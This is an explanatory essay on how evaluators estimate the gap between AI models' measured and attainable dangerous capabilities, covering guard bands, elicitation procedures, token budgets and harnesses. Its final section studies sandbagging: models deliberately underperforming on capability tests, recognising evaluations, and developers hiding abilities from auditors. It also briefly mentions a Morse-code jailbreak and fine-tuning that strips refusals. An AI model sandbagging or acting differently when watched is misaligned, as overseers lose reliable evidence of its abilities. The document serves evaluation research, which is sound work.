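But the guide assumes that the inspector has already corrected for every significant systematic effect they recognise. A systematic effect, unlike noise, pushes the measurement in the same direction every time. Evaluators recognise the elicitation gap as such an effect but can't correct for it because they don't know its size, so a guard band for noise alone is too narrow. In the worked example, keeping the chance of exceeding the cutoff to 5% would require a band about 8 points wide for noise alone, and about 22 points wide with the three possible gaps included. With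 the wider band, the developer could clear the model only if it scored about 37% or less.

A wider guard band leads to more good items being rejected. OIML gives the example of a batch of 100 electrical resistors, of which 90 meet the specification and 10 don't. The manufacturer tests them all, with a narrow guard band inside each limit, and accepts 84, of which one is faulty. Of the 16 it rejects, seven are good. Metrologists call the probability of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the probability of rejecting a good one the producer's risk, after the people each mistake usually harms. With the same instrument, moving the acceptance limits can lower one of these risks only by raising the other. A more accurate instrument can lower both, and the nearest equivalent for a capability evaluation is better elicitation.

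OIML describes a "shared risk" rule, under which the producer and customer agree not to use a guard band and to share the consequences of mistakes. In AI, the consumer's risk falls largely on third parties, such as the possible victims of a biological attack, who have made no such agreement with the developer. This is a reason to use a guard band, but it doesn't determine how wide the band should be.

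A guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. In another of OIML's examples, police measure speeds with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%, on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. They fine only drivers measured at 107 km/h or more, so they can be at least 99.9% sure the driver was speeding. A developer that restricts a model only when the score is clearly above the cutoff follows the same rule. The rule makes sense for police because a fine is a punishment and the driver should get the benefit of the doubt. Restricting a model is a precaution, and it is hard to see why the developer should get the same benefit.

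### How costs set the tolerance

The worked example used tolerances of 5% and 10% without justifying either. One way to choose is to compare the costs of the two wrong findings. Let *p* be the chance that the attainable score passes the cutoff. Clearing the model then has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of missing a danger, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a needless restriction. Clearing is the cheaper choice, or at least no worse, when

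*p* ≤ cost of needless restriction / (cost of missed danger + cost of needless restriction)

*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives this rule for approving factory processes and describes ordinary guard bands as approximations to it. If missing a danger is 19 times as bad as a needless restriction, the tolerance is 5%. At nine times it is 10%, and at 99 times it is 1%. The model in the worked example has an 18% chance of being dangerous, so clearing it is justified only if missing a danger is less than about four and a half times as bad as restricting the model needlessly. Few people would accept that ratio if the danger were a weapon that could kill thousands.

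The rule becomes awkward when the harm is extreme. If a missed danger were 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the tolerance would be 0.1%. The model in the worked example would fail even if it were known to have no elicitation gap, because sampling noise alone leaves a slightly more than 0.1% chance that it is above the cutoff. But a model above the cutoff leads to an attack only if someone wants to use the ability, gets past the remaining safeguards and carries out the other steps. The expected harm from a missed danger is therefore the harm of an attack multiplied by the added chance of one, and that chance may be small. Including it makes the ratio less extreme, but it is another number that nobody knows well.

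People also disagree about how bad each kind of error is because the errors harm different people. Brundage and colleagues note that when thresholds decide which companies need an audit, some stakeholders would accept unnecessary audits and others would accept missed ones. A developer bears most of the harm from a needless restriction but only part of the harm from an attack. It therefore has a reason to set a higher tolerance than the public would, and to set it after seeing the result. If it had not committed to 5% beforehand, it could look at the 18% and decide that 20% was acceptable.

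The rule offers only two choices, but evaluators can usually also measure again. The strong second team lowered the chance from 18% to 8%, which would clear the model under a 10% tolerance. Measuring again is worthwhile if the wrong finding it might prevent would be worse than the burden of the extra work, as is usually the case for an evaluation this close to a cutoff.

### Where the method fails

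The method needs the probability that the gap exceeds the break-even gap, but not strictly an upper limit on the gap. Very large gaps matter only as part of that probability, though they can't be ignored. If the evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that some undiscovered technique would add 40 points, that possibility alone uses up a 5% tolerance.

Like a rule-out claim, an upper limit is easier to defend for misuse by humans than for a model acting on its own. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests letting a team of testers stand in for human attackers. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might use the model, and are probably more skilled. Developers have to make this comparison explicitly. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, one developer acknowledges that it must allow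 for extra elicitation effort but doesn't justify its claim that its own methods match those of attackers. An upper limit is harder to defend for a model acting on its own because, as Redwood Research points out, some abilities might not come directly from training, so further training couldn't reliably bring them out. Researchers can test an elicitation method by hiding an ability and trying to recover it, but only with an ability they already know about.

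Saturation causes a different problem. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a question as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answer it correctly, and estimates ability from the remaining questions only. If a whole test is saturated, the model is already over any reasonable cutoff and the test can't support a rule-out claim. The developer then needs a harder test, for which there may be no cutoff yet and no experience of how large the gaps tend to be. Partial saturation is easier to overlook. Suppose that 40 of the 100 hacking tasks are so easy that every recent model solves them. The model that solved 45 has then solved only five of the 60 hard ones, and would have to solve 20, four times as many, to reach the cutoff. On a test of evenly graded tasks, the same 15-point gain might require only a modest improvement. An evaluator who applies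 a typical gap from one test to another can therefore get the wrong answer in either direction.

A cutoff that doesn't represent the threshold is a more serious problem, because the rest of the calculation depends on it. If the model in the worked example would really become dangerous at 50%, the chance that it is over the line is 52%. If it would become dangerous only at 70%, the chance is about 2%. A ten-point mistake in the cutoff matters more than any dispute about the gap. The OIML guide doesn't address such mistakes, because it treats the limit as a fixed number and leaves errors in setting it outside the measurement uncertainty. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls for panels that include weapons experts, biodefence practitioners, and biosecurity experts who can relate test scores to real-world help. Evaluators could ask such a panel for a range of cutoffs and repeat the calculation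 across the range.

Finally, the gap may grow after the test. Suppose users find techniques within a year that add five points to each of the three possible gaps. The chance of passing the cutoff then rises from 18% to 33%, although the model hasn't changed. Some techniques are hard to foresee. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, and people discovered this only after its release. Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation as methods improve, but this works only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Before publishing the weights, the developer would have to estimate how capable the whole research community might make the model, and Redwood Research doubts it could.

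### When materiality can't be determined

For an error of known size, the evaluator corrects the score and sees whether the finding changes. For an unknown gap, the equivalent is to compare the chance of passing the cutoff with the tolerance, using every set of assumptions that a reasonable expert might defend:

- The gap is immaterial if the chance stays within the tolerance under all of them.
- It is material if the chance exceeds the tolerance under all of them.
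- Its materiality cannot be determined if the answer depends on which assumptions one chooses, or if nobody can defend any particular range.

The worked example can fall into any of these categories, depending on the tolerance. With a chance of between 6% and 31%, the gap is material at a tolerance of 5% and immaterial at 35%, while at 10% its materiality cannot be determined. A material gap changes the finding from "below" to "undetermined", but doesn't mean that the model is over the threshold.

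Metrologists sometimes face the same situation. OIML shows a measurement whose range of uncertainty extends past the limit and labels it "conformity cannot be decided". The label applies when the inspector knows only the range. An inspector who also knew the probability of each value in that range could calculate the chance that the item meets the limit, and then decide. Evaluators usually have neither a firm range nor firm probabilities, so undecided cases will be common.

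The main argument for treating the third category as material is that it gives developers a reason to look for a gap. Suppose two developers have the same model, the same score of 45% and a tolerance of 10%. One pays for a strong second team, which finds nothing, and clears its model with an 8% chance of a material error. The other does no further work, so its gap stays in the third category. If that category counted as immaterial, both could release their models, and the second developer would have saved the money and avoided the possibility of a team finding something. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a more direct argument, that uncertainty about what a system can do may weaken people's control over it even if its abilities haven't increased. A developer can't choose the right safeguards for an ability it hasn't managed to measure.

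*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also gives the simplest opposing argument, that gaps in an evaluation don't prove that a dangerous ability exists. Treating them as proof could lead to restrictions on many harmless models. A strict rule also has the same problem as the justification test. If current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability, as the Singapore Consensus holds, almost every model would fall into the third category. The incentive argument would then fail, because a developer gains nothing from careful elicitation if it faces the same restriction anyway.

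For very rare harms, even a developer with unlimited goodwill might not be able to get enough evidence from testing. Kaur considers whether a test of up to 100,000 prompts that produces no harmful output can show that a model's rate of harmful output has been halved. If the original rate was below about 1.4 in 100,000, the clean result can't even double the odds that the rate was halved. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger tests and look for other kinds of evidence.

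The disagreement is easier to resolve if we ask whether the developer could settle it with a reasonable amount of work. Vishwarupe and colleagues have a similar category for claims about behaviour, and treat claims in it as weakened until a further audit. They distinguish cases where the auditor lacks access, budget or tools from cases where no suitable comparison exists even in principle. In the first kind, it is fair to treat the gap as material, because the developer can usually supply what is missing and the restriction lasts only until it does. The evaluator should say what evidence would be enough, so that the developer knows what to provide.

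If no feasible test could settle the matter, the developer still has no right to claim that its model is below the threshold, but an automatic restriction could last forever, so the choice of safeguards has to rest on something other than the score. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for an AI agent that writes code. If the agent can underperform on purpose, every statement about its ability carries an error that nobody can measure. The safety case therefore relies on controls that don't depend on such statements, including checks on the code the agent produces and physical safeguards that work the same way however capable the agent is. Controls like these are practical inside one company's workspace, where the safety case assumes that nobody deliberately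 misuses the system. They offer much less protection against a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, and none once the model's weights are public.

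## How is the elicitation gap estimated, and how large has it been?

The worked example used invented probabilities for the size of the gap. Evaluators can estimate the gap from evidence by testing a model, improving its prompts, tools or training or giving it more computing time, and then testing it again. Published gains range from roughly zero to more than 60 percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo's gain on a security test, from 5% to 71%, is near the top of that range. The range is too wide to be of much use unless we know how good the first attempt was and what the evaluators changed.

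### How evaluators look for missed ability

METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, published step-by-step guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work. They are meant to let the evaluator make this estimate without doing all of that work first. The guidelines predate today's models, but most of the steps still apply.

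The evaluator first splits the tasks into a development set and a test set. All the work on prompts and tools uses the development tasks, and only the test tasks count towards the score. Suppose an evaluator instead tries ten sets of prompts on the hacking test from the worked example and reports the best score. Each set has a true score of 45%, with a standard error of 5 points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the ten will on average score about 53%, nearly 8 points too high, and the evaluator will report an elicitation gap that doesn't exist. Scoring the chosen prompts on separate tasks removes this error.

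Next comes basic elicitation. The developer or evaluator fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it a harness in which it can reason step by step, run commands and keep track of long tasks. If several versions of the model or harness exist, the evaluator uses the one that performs best. The evaluator then reads the model's failed attempts on the development tasks and sorts the failures:

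- Spurious failures have little to do with ability and are easy to fix on any task. Examples are a refusal, a crash, or a bug that cuts the instructions short.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea.
- Trade-offs have an easy fix that works for one task but may cause trouble on others. An agent (a model that acts through tools) may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could make it careless elsewhere.

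The evaluator fixes the spurious failures, tries in good faith to reduce the others through training or a better harness, and repeats. Under METR's rule, the evaluator can stop when no spurious failures remain and they have either dealt with every major type of failure, or dealt with the five most important and found that new types keep appearing.

The evaluator runs the test set only after this. Spurious failures can occur there too, and the evaluator may fix the problem and rerun the task, correct it during the attempt and let the attempt continue, or count the attempt as a success. Real failures still count as failures. If the model solves 45 of 100 hacking tasks, and ten of its 55 failures are refusals or crashes, counting those ten as successes gives a score of 55%. Rerunning them takes longer but gives a more accurate score, somewhere between 45% and 55%. OpenAI used the quicker method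 when it counted GPT-Rosalind-6's refusals as correct answers.

METR adds several checks. If a model fails many easy tasks, the elicitation is probably poor. If it does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the evaluator may have tailored the prompts too closely to the development tasks. A score that falls after the evaluator has excluded or rerun some attempts is evidence of gaming. An outside reviewer can also read the transcripts and confirm that the evaluator categorized every failure correctly. Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. They don't have to claim that none exists, and METR concedes that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that brings a large gain within a week.

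The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also standardised its elicitation experiments. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises AISI's checklist. Researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and guard against leaked answers. They look for obvious failures and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report experiments that found no improvement, which keeps colleagues from repeating them and gives a fairer record of how often elicitation improves performance.

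This takes a lot of labour. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete its procedure within a month. Software can now help with the reading. AISI's open-source tool, Transect, lets evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Somebody still has to decide whether a failure was spurious, and a wrong decision changes the score. When METR published the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that its categories were valid. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

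### Why the result is a lower limit

Suppose a model scores 30% in a simple harness and 38% after weeks of elicitation work. The gap in the first test was at least 8 points, and it was 20 points if a better team could have reached 50%. The experiment doesn't measure the gap that remains above 38%, but a rule-out claim depends on that gap because the developer will compare the 38% with the cutoff.

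Even the lower limit isn't reliable if the improved score is inflated, whether by chance or by an evaluator who counts too many failures as spurious. Following METR's stopping rule doesn't provide an upper limit, because the rule defines when the evaluator has done enough work and doesn't measure how much ability is left to find.

### Early measurements

In a companion study, METR (2024) tried to measure how much ability further work on a model usually adds. It built agents on successive versions of GPT-4 and ran them on 195 tasks, including programming, server repair, research questions and a few simple hacking exercises. The raw model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, had a success rate of 5%. The version released in June 2023 reached 30% in the same basic harness. The rate rose to 38% after METR improved the prompts, added tools, and trained a second model to rate eight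 possible actions at each step so that the agent could take the best.

METR estimates that OpenAI's training added 26 points, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best harness. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Both scores have a margin of error of 6 points, so if their errors were independent, the true gain from METR's work could have been anywhere from zero to about 16 points. The agents faced the same tasks, which may narrow that range, but the result would still have given little reassurance to a developer with a break-even gap of 10 points.

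METR's figures may be too high. For some types of task, it used only those on which a similar agent had already had some success, which probably exaggerated the differences between agents, and it spent just a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The figures may also be too low. The tasks had little to do with dangerous skills, for which OpenAI may have done less training and left more room for improvement, and METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed a limited form of training. METR also found that two popular open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than its simplest one with the same model. An evaluator who picks a standard harness and assumes that it can only help may therefore be lowering the score.

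The other early study, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), reviewed five types of improvement: tool use, prompting, harnesses, choosing the best of several answers, and generating better training data. It estimated the gains in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power the developer would have needed in the original training to get the same improvement. Epoch AI, the research group that published the study, reports that some techniques were worth 5 to 20 times more training compute and cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

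To compare such a figure with a cutoff, an evaluator must first convert it into points, and the conversion depends on the test. A gain of 5 to 20 times equals about 7 to 13 points if the score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, and about 21 to 39 points if it rises by 30. The figures also come from techniques that worked well, so they are a poor guide to what an average attempt would add.

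### What fine-tuning has revealed

Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch.

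Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further on biology. On Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form questions that the released model refuses to answer, the score rose from zero to above that of human experts. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, the model remained below the experts even after training aimed at that skill. Having many copies of the model vote on each answer did not raise scores on the two biology tests where they tried it.

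To judge whether the result was dangerous, they compared the retrained model with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold. The retrained model was one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, the two were about level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach "High" in biology or hacking even after this training. (METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations.)

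This is one of the more convincing attempts to limit the gap, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But it depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. If OpenAI underestimated o3, a model that performed like o3 could also be over the threshold. Wallace and colleagues also measured the competing open-weight models without any such training, so they understate what an attacker could get from those models, as they acknowledge.

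*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much danger a model's refusals hide. It multiplied the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects by the share of harmful requests the model complies with, before and after its safeguards were removed. For example, a hypothetical model with 70% accuracy that complies with 10% of harmful requests scores 7%. If it complies with 90% after its safeguards are removed, it scores 63%, although its accuracy is unchanged. Across two families of models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the difference between the two scores grew with model size.

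Part of the reason is that a refusal lowers the score more when the model would otherwise have given a better answer. The difference would therefore be larger for a more knowledgeable model even if safeguards worked equally well at every size, so an evaluator can't measure the effect of refusals on a small model and apply it to a large one. The well-known remedy is to test a helpful-only version, which closes most of this gap. Dombrowski and colleagues found little sign that developers of open-weight models were doing this, and note that developers usually test only the safety-trained version before release.

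### How scores change with the token budget

Evaluators usually limit the tokens, turns or time an agent can use in a test. In the 2024 METR study, the agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, but newer models can benefit from far more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets on their private hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

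Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. AISI illustrates this with a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points each. At that rate, about seven times as many tokens would close a break-even gap of 15 points.

An attacker needs no special skill to exploit this gap, only a small amount of money. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and at most $60. An evaluator has to spend much more, because a reliable score requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

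A low token limit affects results most on longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best current models on AISI's hacking tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours at 50 million, so an evaluator using the smaller budget would have underestimated it by a factor of about seven. AISI had published its own estimates at the smaller budget, which it described at the time as relatively low. The trend in time horizons over the past year is also about 60% steeper when measured at the larger budget.

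The same pattern holds in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. AISI ran seven models on two ranges and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no levelling off. One range, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million limit. A later version of that model levelled off below the limit, but by then it was completing most of the steps.

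Outside hacking, results are mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models larger budgets than usual on five public tests. They let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the best one.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 3.5 points |
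| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 1.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | Under 0.1 points |

The last column, calculated from the others, helps explain the small gain of 1.3 points on TerminalBench. The budget rose by less than half a doubling, and all six models were still improving at the end. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The averages for the first two tests hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

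AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues tested something close to this by telling the models whether each answer was right in half of the attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A hacker usually gets such feedback just by trying an attack and seeing whether it works. Somebody trying to grow a virus may wait days for a result and then not know which step failed. The large gaps in hacking tests are therefore weak evidence of equally large ones in biology. Counting the best of many answers also overstates what a model can do for a user who couldn't tell which answer was best. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most of the tests.

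These curves offer a better stopping rule than a count of failures. An evaluator can keep raising the budget until the score stops rising, and AISI is trying to define minimum budgets on this basis. If the money runs out while the score is still rising, the evaluator at least knows that the score is too low.

### How much the harness matters

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests sceptics' long-held suspicion that models would do much better in the coding products AI companies tune for them than in METR's general-purpose harnesses. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, then compared their time horizons with those in its own harnesses. To allow for chance, it recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the resamples, which is almost exactly a tie. Codex came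 out ahead in only 14.5%, so METR's harness may have been slightly better, though the difference was not significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens made almost no difference.

Both products are designed for a human user who checks in from time to time, but METR's tasks have no such user. GPT-5 often ended its work in Codex by offering to do more, though nobody was there to reply. METR thinks minor changes to the products might bring moderate gains, but doubts that a version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex would more than double the time horizon. Even a doubling could matter on a test with a cutoff.

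A model can perform much worse if its harness lacks something the model needs. In its 2024 study, METR found that one of the open-source harnesses performed very poorly until METR added a way to shorten long outputs and a time limit on commands.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a hacking test in a standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 95% in a harness that also lets it keep notes during a long task. The 60% is the fairer figure for comparing models from different companies, but the 95% is better for a safety evaluator, who needs to know what a user could achieve. If the cutoff were 80%, the choice of harness would decide the finding.

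METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex found no such effect, probably because all of those harnesses can keep an agent working through a long task. An evaluator who wants to find a large gap should therefore look for functions the harness lacks before refining one that already works.

### Can past gaps predict the next one?

If elicitation gaps were stable, an evaluator could use past measurements to forecast new ones. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel made an early attempt to predict gains in compute-equivalent terms and warned that it contained a lot of guesswork. Forecasts over a short range are more promising. If a score has risen steadily as the budget grew from 1 million to 50 million tokens, an evaluator can make a fair guess at the score for 100 million. AISI is working on ways to predict results at large budgets from cheaper runs.

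Forecasts from one generation of models to the next have a poor record. Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely helped on AISI's hacking tasks, because models soon lost track of what they were doing. The next models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, which an evaluator relying on the earlier results would not have expected. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones generally kept improving. The elicitation gap can therefore grow from one model to the next even when the evaluator does the same work.

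New techniques are even harder to anticipate. METR's 2024 study could not have included the training that OpenAI introduced later that year with its o1 models, which taught them to reason at length before answering. Nobody could have estimated the effect of that training from the earlier gains that better prompts and tools produced.

The published record is also unrepresentative. It probably exaggerates the typical gain, because a jump from 5% to 71% makes a memorable paper, while work that gains nothing usually goes unpublished. METR's finding about Claude Code and Codex is an exception. For the most dangerous skills, the bias may run the other way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share, so some of the largest gaps may never be published.

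The baseline for a published gain is often unclear. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of academic papers that test language models. Of the full papers that tested reasoning models, only 21% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a later improvement came from clever elicitation or from turning on a standard feature.

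Gringras and Salahshoor also show how small shortfalls can compound. If each of nine settings independently lowers a model's performance by a tenth, the model reaches only 39% of its potential performance. They caution that real settings interact and can compensate for one another. Most experiments change one or two things at a time, so they are a poor guide to a test in which several things are slightly wrong.

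Past gaps are still better than no evidence, provided the evaluator chooses comparable ones. A gap measured on a hacking test with a small budget is weak evidence about the gap on a biology test of a helpful-only model. The best evidence would come from evaluators who predicted the remaining gap at release and checked it a year later. METR proposed this kind of check in 2024, along with asking a second team to try to beat the first team's score. If developers published the results, evaluators could base the probabilities in calculations like the worked example on a record of past predictions and outcomes.

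### Small gaps or unknowable ones?

One view is that the gap is small for a model that competent people have already trained and tested. METR's work added 8 points to GPT-4's score, after OpenAI's had added 26, and two years later the best-known coding products did not beat METR's harnesses. Larger budgets hardly changed the results on SWE-Bench Pro or HealthBench. Even OpenAI's training specialists could not bring gpt-oss up to the company's "High" threshold. Diminishing returns are also to be expected, since developers sell these models and have already found most of the easy improvements.

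Barnett and Thiergart share the opposing view that no number of failed attempts can establish an upper limit on the gap. Outsiders have more time and far more people than evaluators do. In a forum discussion of *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, one participant argues that the most capable version of a model doesn't yet exist when the developer releases it. The commercial argument for diminishing returns also applies less to dangerous skills, because developers have little reason to improve them and often train their models not to show them.

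The first view is well supported for a narrow class of tests, in which the model was trained competently and isn't refusing or underperforming on purpose, the harness works, and the score has stopped rising with the budget. Recent experiments under those conditions have rarely found large gains, so a developer with a break-even gap of 30 points has good reason for confidence. That confidence isn't justified if the break-even gap is 5 points, because the experiments are too small to reliably detect a 5-point gain.

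Hacking tests on the newest models do not meet the last condition. Scores were still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models in AISI's main set of hacking tasks, so the gap there is real and easy for an attacker to exploit. Similar performance across coding harnesses is not a good reason to treat those scores as close to the maximum. Nobody can prove an upper limit, as the second view holds, but a curve that is still rising just below the cutoff is strong evidence that the gap is large enough to change the finding.

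## What if the model underperforms on purpose?

A score that levels off as the token budget rises suggests that more ordinary elicitation wouldn't raise it much. But a sandbagging model's score could level off too, because extra tokens don't help a model that is failing on purpose.

The best-known cause of deliberate underperformance is strategic. For example, a model may answer badly because it reasons that a high score would bring restrictions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes more ordinary causes. A developer may try to remove a dangerous skill but only hide it, or may train a model to stop refusing and get one that complies but does the task badly. A developer could also hide an ability from auditors on purpose, which *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares to Volkswagen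 hiding its cars' high emissions.

### Why sandbagging differs from weak elicitation

Poor prompts and tight budgets tend to lower many scores at once, so the gap measured on one test helps predict the gap on a similar one. Sandbagging, however, may affect only the tests that decide whether the model crosses the threshold. The model in the worked example scored 45% on a hacking test with a cutoff of 60%. Suppose that new prompts and tools add only three points on each of five other tests, in subjects such as programming and mathematics. If weak elicitation were the only worry, the evaluator could expect a small gap on the hacking test too. But if the model underperforms on purpose only on hacking, the other five results would look the same, so they are no evidence about the gap on the hacking test.

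A wide break-even gap is also less reassuring if the model may be sandbagging. Weak elicitation rarely lowers a score by 40 points on a well-run test, so if it is the only possible error, a model that scores 20% probably can't reach the cutoff. But sandbagging has no typical size. A model that could score 65% might score 55% or 20%, and the lower score would look safer. The lower score might also be easier to catch, because it would fit badly with the model's results on related tasks.

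According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that frontier models could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. The models were following instructions, so this is evidence that they can underperform selectively, not that they are inclined to.

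### Two ways to rule it out

Redwood Research says a developer must do one of two things before claiming that elicitation limits the risk from a model acting on its own. The developer can argue that sandbagging is unlikely, in which case prompting a helpful-only model is enough. Or it can train the model on tasks where it might sandbag and show that this training removes the behaviour.

Helpful-only training isn't enough by itself to prevent deliberate underperformance. It probably removes a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, because that reluctance would show up throughout the training, which would correct it. But a model that holds back only on a few strategically important tests might never do so during helpful-only training, and then the training couldn't correct it.

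Redwood Research lists three kinds of evidence that sandbagging is unlikely: the model can't come up with a sandbagging strategy, its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or its failures are mostly on the harder questions, as is normal. A sandbagging model also faces a dilemma, because low scores on only a few tasks stand out, but if it holds back on many, the engineers trying to improve it will probably train the habit away by accident.

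The dilemma applies to skills that developers understand and want. They would be suspicious of a model that programs very well but can't exploit a simple security flaw. For a less familiar skill, such as colluding with another AI system, nobody knows what score to expect, so a deliberately low one would not stand out. Trends are also weak evidence of what to expect for abilities that tend to improve suddenly.

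Redwood Research thought that models at the time were not capable of targeted sandbagging. That judgement needs revisiting, because Taylor and colleagues found by late 2025 that frontier models already had many of the abilities sandbagging requires, including recognising when they are being tested.

### Do models know when they are being tested?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Across random pairs of one test transcript and one real one, the weakest models rated the test transcript as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors.

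These figures show what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. But this assumes the models answered honestly, and a model could sandbag on this test too.

Models also mention tests without being asked. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming, as Li and colleagues note. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that Anthropic found more of this behavior in Opus 4.8 than in the recent Opus 4.7 and Mythos models, although results from Anthropic's automated auditing tool suggested the opposite. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment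 of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that all six models it studied represent tests and real use differently in their internal activity.

It is less clear whether models act on noticing a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from this year. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models change their behaviour little when they say they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. Recognising a test can also raise a model's capability score, because the model may find a way to cheat.

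Developers do check for sandbagging directly. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on another of Anthropic's system cards, quotes the company as saying that it took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of partly trained and finished versions of the model. It then had a model grade them for sandbagging or refusals. A sample of that size would almost certainly include an example if a sandbagging model revealed what it was doing in one transcript in 200, but even a million transcripts might not help if it never put its reasoning into words. According to the commentary, Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. That is reasonable if the model has to think a strategy through in writing, but much less so if it doesn't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more cautious about its alignment tests, warning that an absence of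 observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be read together with the findings on test awareness and the limits of monitoring.

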